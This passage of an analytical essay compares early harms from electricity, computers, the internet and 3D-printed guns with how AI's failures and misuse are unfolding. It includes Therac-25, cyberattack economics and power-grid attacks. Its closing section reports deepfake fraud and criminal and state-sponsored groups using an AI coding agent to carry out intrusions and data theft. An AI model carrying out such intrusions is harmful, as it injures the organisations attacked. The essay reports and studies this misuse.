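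The third rival explanation is that AI's developers built what they needed themselves. Bresnahan makes this argument about the minicomputer, which engineers made for other engineers. OpenAI gives three reasons why software came first: code gives an agent clear context, tests make its output easier to verify, and better coding speeds up AI research itself. The second reason is the error rule, and the third is the developers' own interest. That interest may explain why Claude, which Anthropic has aimed at programmers, is so much more of a coding tool than ChatGPT, but it does not explain why marketing, where a poor draft wastes a few minutes, leads AI use among American firms.

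The recent spread of agents could help test these explanations. Between February and June 2026, the number of people using Codex each week grew 108-fold in companies' legal work and only fivefold in engineering. OpenAI does not give the starting numbers, so legal use may still be far smaller: 100 lawyers would become 10,800, while 100,000 engineers would become 500,000. Lawyers have no equivalent of a test suite, and an invented court case can do them serious harm. If they still come to rely on agents as heavily as programmers do, without an easier way to check the work, the developers' early focus on their own trade will look like a better explanation for software's lead than tolerance for error.

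## Where the first accidents happened with electricity and computers

A technology can be profitable for the firm that uses it and still do a great deal of harm, because small losses add up over many uses and some fall on other people. Electricity and computers are old enough to check whether the first harms occurred where people feared they would. With electricity, they largely did. With computers, people feared faulty programs and machines that would act on their own, but most of the computer-related deaths counted up to 1992 happened when people misread or misdirected a computer with no known fault.

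### Overhead wires in New York

In the 1880s, electric light companies strung their wires over New York's streets among the telegraph, telephone and burglar alarm lines. History News Network blames the tangle for a series of deaths among citizens and electrical workers. Telegraph current was normally too weak to kill, but arc streetlights ran on thousands of volts. A telegraph line that touched an arc-light wire could kill a lineman who had handled telegraph lines safely for years.

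New York City saw the danger of overhead wires early and passed a law requiring companies to bury them. In March 1888 a blizzard brought down poles all over the city, and the electric companies shut off most of their current to avoid accidents. According to a City University of New York history, the *Tribune* reminded readers that week that the companies had the money to obey the law. The companies kept resisting, and the Brush Electric Company threatened to leave the city.

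On 8 October 1889 a live wire killed the lineman Charles Erdmann. A coroner's report that year called the overhead wires "a constant danger to life". Mayor Hugh Grant asked New York's Board of Electrical Control to have all the badly insulated wires removed, but the board did not adopt his motion, according to the NYC Municipal Archives. On 11 October John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, died on a pole in front of thousands of people, and his body hung in the wires for more than an hour. Feeks's companion said he could not help because he did not know the electric wires, according to a press account kept by the National Library of New Zealand.

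Three days later Grant had the arc lights switched off. The companies delayed him with an injunction, but once they lost it the city cut down miles of wire. According to an 1890 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the Brush company had dismissed all its men and New York was preparing to go back to gas. Over the next few years the poles came down and thousands of wires went underground.

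Edison also supported Grant. The New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right* reported on 10 October that both men thought no insulation could make the wires safe. Edison had a commercial interest in the matter, since his company sold low-voltage current through underground cables and competed with firms that used high voltages. Fire insurers were more concerned with wiring inside buildings, where a bad connection could start a fire. They backed a laboratory in Chicago that began testing electrical equipment in 1894, and in 1897 they helped write the first National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules.

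These accounts describe individual victims, so they show where electricity killed people but not how often. They also show that New Yorkers had foreseen the place and the cause, and that the companies' resistance caused the delay. People could hardly have foreseen the hazard that replaced this one. In January 1915 two cables shorted under Broadway, and smoke from their burning insulation filled the subway, which had not existed in 1889. The Bowery Boys' *The Horror Underground* (2015) reports one death and hundreds of injuries.

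### What people feared from computers

Some early computer users expected errors to become rare. *Miscomputation in software* (2017) mentions a comment from about 1949 that coding errors and hardware faults could both be "expected, in time, to become infrequent". Hardware faults did become fairly rare, but coding errors did not.

The public had more dramatic fears, such as the spaceship computer that kills most of the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Accidental nuclear war was a more serious worry, and it had a basis. Capers Jones's *Quantifying Software Failure and Disasters* describes a Soviet early-warning system that mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. The rules called for a reprisal, but the duty officer reasoned that the United States would never attack with only five missiles.

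In a 1994 study reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count every accidental death related to computers, worldwide, up to the end of 1992. He went through a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann had been collecting reports of failures since 1976, then looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation of each case. He counted a death if the computer was an important cause of the accident, even if it was not the only one. He found 1,075 deaths, plus "tens" more among cancer patients who had received too little radiation at a British hospital.

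| Main computer-related cause | Deaths | Largest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fault or interference | 48 | US military helicopters, 22; the warship *Sheffield*, 20 |
| Software error | 30 | US barracks hit by a missile, 28; Therac-25, 2 |
| Faulty interaction between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" | Iranian airliner, 290; Korean airliner, 269; airliner in Antarctica, 257 |
| Too little information to say | 9 | |

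MacKenzie gives the total as 1,100 deaths, plus or minus 1,000. A stricter definition would lower it considerably, and unreported cases could roughly double it. The share of deaths from each cause also depends heavily on three airliners, which account for 816 of the 1,075 deaths. Without them, the share caused by software errors would be about 12 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

In two of those three disasters, armed forces shot down a civilian plane. The Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace in 1983, apparently because its autopilot was following the compass instead of the navigation system. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft. They thought it was descending, although the ship's computers had correctly tracked it as climbing. The large display screen did not show altitude in real time. A less computerized American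 ship nearby identified the plane correctly.

The 28 deaths were at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, when a Patriot air-defence battery did not fire at an incoming Iraqi missile. Its software measured time with a small rounding error, which grew until someone restarted the system. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds. After more than 100 hours, the error was about a third of a second, and the missile could travel hundreds of metres in that time. The army had warned users about very long runs but assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

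Robots come closest to the popular idea of a machine out of control, but most of the robot deaths in MacKenzie's data involved workers who had stepped within reach of a powered-up machine, often to repair or adjust it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a later study of 25 severe accidents with robots or similar machines, in which about 20 per cent happened while the machine was running undisturbed. The same paper reports 61 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015, or two to three a year.

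MacKenzie's count reassured the computer scientist Tony Hoare. In a passage that John Regehr quotes on his blog, Hoare recalls that fears about faulty programs had started a large research effort on proving programs correct, and concludes that the problem was "far less serious than predicted". He puts software deaths at ten or so among several thousand, which does not match MacKenzie's 30 among about 1,100, though software's share is small either way. Software had turned out surprisingly reliable although programmers seldom proved anything about it, which MacKenzie called the "Hoare paradox". *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) explains that MacKenzie and Hoare both credited better programming languages, inspection and testing.

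MacKenzie suggests that fear may also have helped. A blog outline of the 1994 article (yabrielus, 2018) lists "self-negating prophecies" among its conclusions, meaning that people can make computers safer by believing they are dangerous, or dangerous by believing they are safe. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the accidents that precautions prevented. The millennium bug, which people feared would crash computers that stored only two digits of the year, had few notable consequences in January 2000. That could mean the repairs worked or the danger was small.

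### What the news recorded

Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014) looked at a much wider range of harm in *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*. They collected 386,381 English-language articles from 1980 to 2012 that contained the word "glitch" and grouped them into 58,577 stories. They then read a sample of 6,705, of which 3,977 were about software.

Delay was the most common harm, appearing in 40.4 per cent of the software stories. Loss of money, data or goods appeared in 12.5 per cent, and death in 1.2 per cent, or 47 stories. Government accounted for 22 per cent of the stories, information services for 16 per cent, finance for 14 per cent and health for only 3 per cent. Deaths were more likely in transport and government. The failures that got the most attention were rarely the most harmful, and only one of the top 100 stories, about sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, reported any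 deaths.

The 47 stories reported at least 1,691 deaths. Ko and colleagues scaled this up to about 15,000 for all the stories in their collection. That estimate is probably too high, because their sample included every story with six or more articles and only some of the smaller ones. Fatal accidents tend to get a lot of coverage, so the stories left out probably had fewer deaths each. Ko and colleagues also counted deaths that journalists blamed partly on software, often before any investigation had finished.

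### Uses, errors and checks

A short calculation helps to explain why the common harms and the deadly ones appeared in different places. Exposure means how many times, and by how many people, a technology is used in a given setting. If *N* is the number of uses, *e* the share that go wrong and *c* the share of errors that some safeguard catches, then

expected uncaught errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

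Suppose people use an everyday system a million times, it makes an error 0.1 per cent of the time, and checks catch 90 per cent of the errors. About 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 100 errors get through. Suppose specialists use another system a thousand times, and it makes an error 1 per cent of the time, but they catch 99 per cent of the errors. The expected number that get through is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1. The everyday system lets through a thousand times as many errors, although someone who compared only the error rates would worry about the specialists' system.

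Severity, the cost of each uncaught error, is a separate factor, as it was in the error rule for AI. If an error costs $50 in the everyday system and $50,000 in the specialists' system, both have an expected loss of $5,000 per period. But the everyday system would have about a hundred small losses in each period, while the specialists' system would have none in about nine periods out of ten. A safety record covering only a few years could therefore make the specialists' system look harmless.

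Accidents involving airliners and warships are extremely severe, and they dominate MacKenzie's count. Office systems have high exposure and low severity, so Ko's count consists mostly of delays. Exposure alone can cause many unexpected injuries. Live Science's *Look Out! Computer Injuries Spike* reports that American hospital data up to 2006 recorded more than 78,000 people hurt in accidents with computer equipment. Between 1989 and 2003, the share of households with a computer rose from 15 to 62 per cent.

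### The Therac-25

The best-documented accidents caused by software happened in cancer clinics. The Therac-25, a radiation machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons or deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and another device spread out the resulting rays. If the strong beam reached a patient without the target and the spreader in place, it would deliver a massive overdose.

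Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstruct what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, the computer was an added convenience. Safe control of the radiation beam depended on separate protective circuits and on mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine unless its parts are in a safe position. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of these devices. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly by reusing code from an older machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

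AECL installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines, and six patients received overdoses. The first overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. The patient told the technician "You burned me", and he replied that this was not possible. The next two were in Hamilton, Ontario, in July and in Yakima, Washington, in December. In February 1986 AECL told the Yakima clinic that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it knew about the one in Hamilton, which it had blamed on a faulty switch.

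On 21 March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose, and AECL suggested that the hospital might have an electrical fault. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed another patient. Leveson and Turner think the software fault might have taken much longer to understand without the persistent investigation of Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist. Entering data in a particular way switched the machine from X-rays to electrons but left the beam at X-ray strength, and the screen did not show this. The sixth overdose happened in Yakima in January 1987. Wilfrid Laurier University's *How to Kill People with Bad Software* puts that dose at 8,000 to 10,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, when the doctors had prescribed 86.

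The number of deaths is uncertain because several patients already had terminal cancer. MacKenzie attributes two deaths to the overdoses, while *Software is infrastructure* (2025) lists six.

AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant hours of use. By a rough estimate, that much use would probably not have revealed the fault. If each of the eleven machines gave 30 treatments a day, 250 days a year, for three years, they gave 247,500 treatments, and six overdoses would be about one in 41,000. At four treatments an hour, 2,700 hours would cover 10,800 treatments, with about a 77 per cent chance of no overdose. The real chance of missing the fault was probably higher, since the fault depended on an unusual way of entering data.

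The Therac-20 had related software faults, but nobody noticed them until after the Therac-25 accidents. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) describes how students unfamiliar with the machine entered faulty settings and blew fuses. The hardware stopped the overdose each time, so users saw the blown fuses as a minor nuisance rather than a warning.

### Removing an old safeguard

Safeguards that work well tend to hide the errors they catch, which makes them look unnecessary. Their cost is also easy to see, while the accidents they prevent do not appear in any budget. Leveson and Turner noticed that more companies were deciding hardware interlocks were not worth the expense.

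Dropping a check because the technology has improved can let many more errors through. The specialists' system has 1,000 uses, an error rate of 1 per cent and checks that catch 99 per cent of errors, so the expected number of uncaught errors is 0.1. If a new model halves the error rate and the managers drop the check because the machine is now better, that number rises to 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, fifty times as many. To break even without the check, the new model would need an error rate of 0.01 per cent, a hundredfold improvement. The better the old safeguard was, the more the new technology has to improve to replace it. People usually put the best safeguards where they are most afraid, so removing one there can do the most damage.

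People in other sectors have also relied on a technology to work as it usually did. In 2005 a software problem disabled tornado warnings in Paducah, Kentucky, and in 2012 a warning system malfunctioned during the Colorado wildfires. Ko and colleagues found that residents in both places had relied entirely on automated phone calls to tell them when to leave. In New York in 1889, telegraph linemen had depended on their wires carrying a weak current, until high-voltage arc-light wires went up beside them.

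Keeping old steps can also do harm. The British hospital in MacKenzie's count, the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary, had always corrected the dose by hand when it treated a tumour from several angles. When it bought planning software in 1982, the staff did not realize that the program already made this correction, so they kept making it by hand as well. About 1,000 patients received too little radiation before anyone noticed in 1991.

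Automation can also be worth having even when it weakens some checks. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that automation tends to make failures rarer but more severe, and notes that commercial flying is extremely safe. In 2004, a bug cut off all voice contact between a Californian control centre and its aircraft, and a backup failed within a minute. Controllers were supposed to restart the system every 30 days to avoid the bug, but nobody had done so. Planes came too close to one another at least five times, but automatic collision-warning devices on board kept them apart.

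All of these cases were chosen in hindsight because they ended in accidents. Nobody has counted the firms that removed a safeguard and had no trouble, so it is impossible to say how risky removing one usually is.

### Harm that nobody records

A plane crash leads to an inquiry, but a wrong entry in a hospital record may never be discovered. The National Research Council cites an American government study of more than 1,000 medical device failures, which found that hospitals and others had reported only about 1 per cent to the regulator. MacKenzie thinks that software errors and radio interference are underreported because they leave no broken part for investigators to find. He also found far fewer deaths from computer-controlled factory machines than there must have been, because the machines usually kill one person at a time on an employer's premises. His definition of a computer-related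 accident excludes some harms, such as deaths in the making of computers, as Martin notes in a review of his book. Ko and colleagues searched for news stories using only the word "glitch", so they probably missed many about privacy and security.

Estimates for hospitals therefore vary widely. In *Computer Bugs in Hospitals*, Thomas and Thimbleby (2018) compare an Australian database, where 0.2 per cent of reported incidents were related to computers, with an American database of medication errors, where almost 25 per cent were. They suggest that if computers contribute to only 1 per cent of preventable deaths in hospitals, the toll in England is 880 a year. That would be most of MacKenzie's worldwide total every year, in a sector that barely appears in his table. But the 1 per cent is an assumption, and their figure for preventable deaths is a high American estimate scaled down to the size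 of Britain.

In one reported case, the death rate on a children's ward rose from 2.8 to 6.6 per cent after the hospital introduced a new computer system. Staff spent time on the computer that they would otherwise have spent with patients. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and one ward may not be typical. No program had crashed and no machine had moved unexpectedly, so a reporter looking for a computer accident would have found none.

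People can also disagree about which deaths to count. When the London Ambulance Service's new dispatch system collapsed in 1992, patients died on the days of the failure. *Software is infrastructure* lists 20 to 30 deaths, but MacKenzie left the case out because the coroners seemed to think that faster ambulances would not have saved the patients.

Few people would have listed accounting software among the systems that might kill. The British Post Office's Horizon system showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and *Software is infrastructure* counts more than 900 false accusations of fraud and 13 suicides. The Post Office treated the software's figures as evidence against the people who ran its branches, so for years the harm appeared in official records as convictions for theft and false accounting.

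## Where the first misuse happened with the internet and 3D printing

Accidents happen where heavy use, errors and weak checks coincide, so a forecaster can look for them by counting uses. Misuse is harder to find this way because a person chooses the target and can keep exploiting the same weakness until someone fixes it. But that person also needs a motive, and will misuse the technology only if there is no easier way to get what they want.

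### What an attack costs

Attackers who want money face a calculation much like a manufacturer's. Suppose an attack costs *F* to prepare and *c* for each target, succeeds with probability *q* and brings in *G* when it succeeds. Attacking *N* targets then yields a profit of

*N* × (*q* × *G* − *c*) − *F*.

A swindler might spend $5,000 on preparation and send ten million emails at a hundredth of a cent each. If one recipient in 100,000 falls for the scam and loses $500, the emails bring in $50,000 and cost $1,000 to send, which leaves a profit of $44,000. At one cent per email, the same scheme would lose $55,000.

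According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attacks that cost about the same however many people they target reach orders of magnitude more people than attacks that need work on each victim. To make a profit, an attacker who does that work has to find people with much more than average to lose. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs, which may occasionally open a bank account. If each name costs $1 to find, a million names cost $1 million. If those names open 200 accounts holding $1,000 each, the attacker loses $800,000.

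The work of preparing attacks also slows the spread of new methods. Allodi, Massacci and Williams tested this in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, using records of two million attacks. Attackers who targeted many computers mostly used simple flaws, tended to exploit only one in each version of a program, and were slow to take up new ones. Experts who follow the latest discoveries may therefore overestimate how soon criminals will use them.

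### Warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor"

The US National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) warned that a modern thief could steal more with a computer than with a gun, and that a future terrorist might do more damage "with a keyboard than with a bomb". In the same year, the writer Winn Schwartau began using the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor", after the Japanese surprise attack of 1941.

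Five years later John Deutch (1996), then director of the US Central Intelligence Agency, told a Senate subcommittee that his greatest concern was a coordinated attack on electric power, air traffic control or finance by hackers, terrorists or foreign states. He called the known thefts from banks "high-technology bank robbery" and said they were not yet a serious threat to national security, although they might grow enough to hurt the economy. He did not know whether there would be an electronic Pearl Harbor, but he predicted "some very, very large and uncomfortable incidents", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Verbatim* (1996).

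Some of the evidence was poor. A statement at a later U.S. Senate hearing cited an estimate of 250,000 attacks on American defence computers in 1995. In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), George Smith, a sceptic who wrote about computer viruses, explained where the number came from. The Defense Department had received about 500 reports, assumed these were only 0.2 per cent of all intrusions, and multiplied by 500. Some of the 500 were harmless probes or mistakes by legitimate users.

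Smith also thought some of the people giving the warnings stood to gain from them. A 1997 Pentagon advisory report recommended $580 million for computer security research, and a main author was an executive at a company that sold computer security. Smith's best argument was that an attacker would need an insider's knowledge to do serious damage to a particular system, and an insider could take a hammer to the computer instead. Deutch had made a similar point when he said terrorists might attack a telephone exchange with a vehicle bomb.

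### What came first

The first famous attack on the internet was the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it in November 1988. A design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled thousands of machines. The usual figure of 6,000, or a tenth of the network, was a guess. Morris had no political aim, earned nothing from the worm and said he had not meant to do damage, so it was partly misuse and partly failure.

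The 1990s attacks listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* were also small and cheap. In 1992 a disgruntled employee disabled a California refinery's emergency alert system, so it could not warn people nearby of a toxic release. In 1996 a hacker used a technique from two hobby magazines to block a New York internet provider for a week. In 1997 a Swedish teenager jammed emergency telephone lines in Miami, and a court fined him the equivalent of $345. The refinery attack could have killed people, and it needed an insider, as Smith would have expected.

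Junk email was older than any of these. In 1978 a salesman at Digital Equipment Corporation sent an advertisement to several hundred ARPANET users, and by the late 2000s most of the world's email was spam. Scammers could also use cheap email to look for victims.

The FBI's complaint centre counted almost $20.9 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2025, up from $4.2 billion in 2020, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). Online fraud accounted for about 85 per cent of the 2025 losses. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) puts losses involving AI at $893 million.

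| Crime | Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion |
| Fraudulent business emails, such as false invoices | $3.05 billion |
| False technical support | $2.1 billion |
| Extortion | $122.5 million |
| Ransomware | $32.3 million |

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is surely far too low in this list. Security Point Break (2026) reports the FBI's warning that many victims leave out lost business and repairs. One attack in 2024, on the American medical payments company Change Healthcare, cost its owner more than $2 billion. Ransomware also needed a complementary change before it could spread. The first well-known example, in 1989, arrived on floppy disks and asked victims to post money to Panama. Ransomware became a large criminal business only in the 2010s, once cryptocurrency let criminals collect payment quickly from anywhere.

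The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counts all fraud, including fraud by telephone, and its database includes the FBI's reports, so the two agencies' totals overlap. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) records three million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. The most common reports, over a million, were about criminals posing as companies or officials. Investment scams caused about half the losses, averaging more than $10,000 each, enough for a criminal to profit from spending weeks on one victim. The FTC also received more than 1.3 million reports of identity theft, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*.

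Most fraud victims do not complain, so the FTC has estimated that the true cost of fraud in 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times what people reported. The figure of 250,000 intrusions was scaled up in the same way. The FTC's estimate has better support, since a study found that only 4.8 per cent of fraud victims complained to the authorities or a consumer body, but it still depends heavily on the assumed reporting rate. The reported totals alone put fraud far ahead of any attack on infrastructure so far.

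### Attacks on power grids

The attack that officials feared eventually happened, but in Ukraine rather than the United States. In December 2015 a Russian group called Sandworm caused several blackouts in the Ivano-Frankivsk region, according to Briefly's *Russian Sandworm Hackers Blamed for Cyberattack on Polish Power Grid*. Power came back within hours.

Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. They used software built to destroy data, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to such attacks. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the hackers cut communications with the sites, but electricity and heat kept flowing. CERT Polska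 (2026) disclosed in August that the campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant. The team linked the attack to Russia's security service, the FSB, while others blamed Sandworm.

The same month, newspapers reported that hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. The plant was a small generator, which the reports did not name (Power Technology, *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days*, 2026). The suspects were Iranian (Zorz, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026). Investigators also suspected Iran-linked hackers of targeting water systems in a dozen American states that month (CBS News, *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time*, 2026). In 1996, Deutch had mentioned Iran as a state that hackers might be helping.

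Criminals have also attacked power companies. In October 2026 a ransomware group said it had broken into an electric cooperative in Colorado, where an intrusion had disrupted billing and telephones (DysruptionHub's *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (2026)). In 2025 organizations in all 16 sectors the American government classes as critical infrastructure reported ransomware attacks. Officials had named the right targets but mostly expected attackers to want destruction rather than payment.

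### Wrong, early or self-defeating

The warnings were 24 years old by the time of the first Ukrainian blackout. Like the early forecasts of video on demand, they seem to have been right about the use, in this case attacks on the power sector, but much too early. They were less accurate about who would attack. Governments caused or probably caused the serious disruptions, while terrorists kept to older methods. In the 2000s Jim Lewis, a former technology official in the Clinton administration, counted more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since 1995 and no major one carried out by computer, according to OODA Loop, a security news site.

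Fear may also have prevented some attacks by prompting better defences. President Clinton set up a programme to protect critical computer systems and put Richard Clarke, a member of the National Security Council staff, in charge, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. Some defences grew out of minor break-ins. After two young Britons got into an Air Force laboratory's computers in 1994, the engineers who had tracked them wrote software to detect intruders and later sold it. Poland's prime minister credited his country's defences with stopping the 2025 attack, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*.

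Better defence probably explains only part of the delay, because skilled attackers kept trying. In August 2026 American authorities disrupted a Chinese-backed hacking campaign that had targeted power companies, among others, for years (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). The lack of a blackout in that time may be due more to China's intentions than to safeguards.

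The focus on infrastructure did have drawbacks. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a study of American public debate from 1991 to 2016, found that government officials did most to spread the image of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and that the press repeated it uncritically. Critics have since argued that this image kept the country focused on the wrong threat when Russia interfered in the 2016 election. Fraud also got less coordinated attention. In March 2026, nearly thirty years after Clarke's appointment, *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit office, reported that there was still no government-wide strategy to counter scams.

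Ranking a rare disaster above common theft can still be right. At 2025's rate of reported losses, an attack that cost $200 billion would have to happen about once a decade to do as much financial damage as internet crime. Nothing close to that has happened, but a long winter blackout could also kill people, and considering that risk is part of a director of intelligence's job.

### Printed guns

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the design of a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People around the world copied the files in the days before the US State Department had them taken down. Politicians and police feared that anyone with a printer could make a gun that had no serial number and that a metal detector might miss.

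The pistol fired a single shot and could break in use, and few criminals wanted one. Everytown (2025), an American group that campaigns for gun control, gathered records from 20 cities. Police there recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to Briefly's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*. The numbers are growing fast but are still small. Everytown's wider data cover nearly 350,000 crime guns from more than 50 cities over five years, or about 70,000 a year (WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025)). Even if the 20 cities accounted for only a third of that total, printed guns would have been about 1.4 per cent of the crime guns recovered there in 2024. Part of the rise may also come from officers learning to recognize printed guns.

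New York's police count both printed guns and guns assembled from bought parts as "ghost guns", meaning homemade guns without serial numbers. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports 10 seizures in 2020 and 293 in 2025. By 10 August 2026 the police had seized 199 ghost guns, compared with 304 at the same point in 2024. The 199 made up about 6 per cent of all the guns seized that year. The police credit the fall to lawsuits and to laws against shipping the parts into the city, but say that printed guns are still increasing. Some people may have turned to printers when the parts became harder to order, but the police gave no separate count of printed guns.

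The more common use is to print parts and combine them with ordinary ones, which avoids the main weaknesses of the all-plastic pistol. In one week of October 2026, New Zealand police seized 67 illegal guns, 88 ordinary parts and 1,489 printed parts (News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026)). LiveNews.co.nz's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) reports that a raid near Christchurch the same week found five working printed guns among hundreds of printed parts, including magazines and suppressors. Neither report says how many of the printed parts would fit factory-made guns. Everytown reports that 28 American cities in 2024 recovered over 1,100 devices that make an ordinary pistol fire automatically. Some people print such devices, but Everytown does not say how many of those recovered were printed.

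European police have found printed guns too. The National Crime Agency's *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed* reports that a British court sentenced a man who built a printed sub-machine gun to 13 years and eight months in prison. In December 2026 a German police union said officers were finding printed guns across the country (*Polizeigewerkschaft warnt vor 3D-gedruckten Waffen*, 2026). But smuggling remains a large source of illegal weapons. One two-week operation in Europe and Asia seized more than 2,800 illegal guns, according to Interpol's *Over 2,800 illegal firearms and 40,000 pieces of ammunition seized* (2026), which stresses the trade in weapons left over from wars.

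Someone who cannot legally buy a gun compares the cost of printing one with the black-market price and the risk of arrest, rather than with a shop price as a household would for other objects. Printed guns should therefore make up the largest share of guns where ordinary guns are hardest to get. New Zealand, Britain and Germany all have much stricter gun laws than the United States, and the New Zealand seizures fit this prediction, but no country publishes counts complete enough to test it properly.

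### Old crimes and new methods

Online fraud and printed guns both served demands that existed before the technology did. Swindlers had long posed as officials or sold worthless investments, and people barred from buying guns had long looked for other ways to get them. Online fraud spread quickly because the internet made swindles easy to repeat. Printed guns were usually worse than the guns buyers could get elsewhere, so they spread slowly until the designs improved or other supplies became scarce. A forecaster in 1990 who listed existing crimes and asked which a network would make easiest could have predicted online fraud, much as someone in 1945 could have identified insurers as early users of computers by looking at who used punched cards.

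This reasoning would not have predicted the Polish attack. The attack took planning against particular sites, used methods that would be harder to reuse once the defenders had studied them, and brought in no money. The profit rule could still explain it if *G* included political gain, but then *G* could be anything and the rule would fit every attack.

Whether a government hacks a power plant depends partly on what other methods it can use. Since 2022 Russia has attacked Ukraine's power stations with missiles and drones, which do far more damage than its hackers did in 2015. Poland belongs to NATO, so a missile strike on a Polish power plant could start a war with the whole alliance. For a government that wanted to damage the plant without starting that war, hacking was one of the few methods left.

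## AI's failures and misuse so far, compared with the warnings

People have warned about AI for decades, and enough harm is now on record to check some of the warnings. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018) was the most detailed early forecast of misuse, with 26 authors from universities, charities and companies. It covered roughly the next five years and left out accidents. It described 19 kinds of attack on digital, physical and political security, including automated hacking, drone swarms and faked videos of state leaders. Brundage and colleagues called these illustrations rather than "definitive forecasts" and expected attackers to invent others, so an attack that hasn't happened counts less against them than a failed prediction would.

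Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI would make spear phishing, meaning scam messages tailored to each victim, much cheaper. If a tailored message takes $10 of labour, fools one person in 200 and brings in $500 when it works, it earns $2.50 on average and the swindler loses $7.50. If software can write the same message for 10 cents, the swindler makes $2.40 on each one, or $24,000 on 10,000 messages, before the cost of preparation. They therefore expected targeted attacks to become common and to reach people who had not been worth the trouble before.

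*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes imagined failures, including a skin-cancer app that misses tumours on dark skin and driverless taxis that brake for a face on a bus advertisement. It also describes software that blacks out a power grid, lets chlorine escape from a chemical plant or fires missile interceptors at a glare in the sky. Most of the scenarios drew on real incidents. The bus scenario resembles a case in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019), in which a Chinese facial recognition system mistook a woman's photograph on the side of a bus for the woman herself and publicly shamed her for jaywalking.

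### Fraud and intrusion

Brundage and colleagues predicted AI fraud well. They expected criminals to imitate voices, and thought chatbots might one day pose as a real person in a video chat. In early 2024 Hong Kong police described a very similar case, in which an employee of the British engineering firm Arup had paid out about 25 million US dollars after a video call where the other participants were deepfakes. Deepfakes are AI-made images, video or sound that imitate real people.

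AI was involved in only about 4 per cent of the internet crime losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025. The true share is probably higher, because victims may never learn that a voice they heard was cloned. But even if it were five times as high, about four-fifths of the losses would not have involved AI.

The forecast about hacking picked the right sector but was somewhat early. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62 per cent of people surveyed at a security conference the year before had expected one within 12 months. The first large cases came to light in 2025. That August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent against about 30 targets and broken into a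 few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the group's campaign.

Reports like these are useful because the company can see what the attacker typed. But each developer sees only the abuse of its own models, and an attacker who runs a freely downloadable model leaves no record with any developer. AI-assisted hacking may therefore have started before 2025.

### Sexual deepfakes

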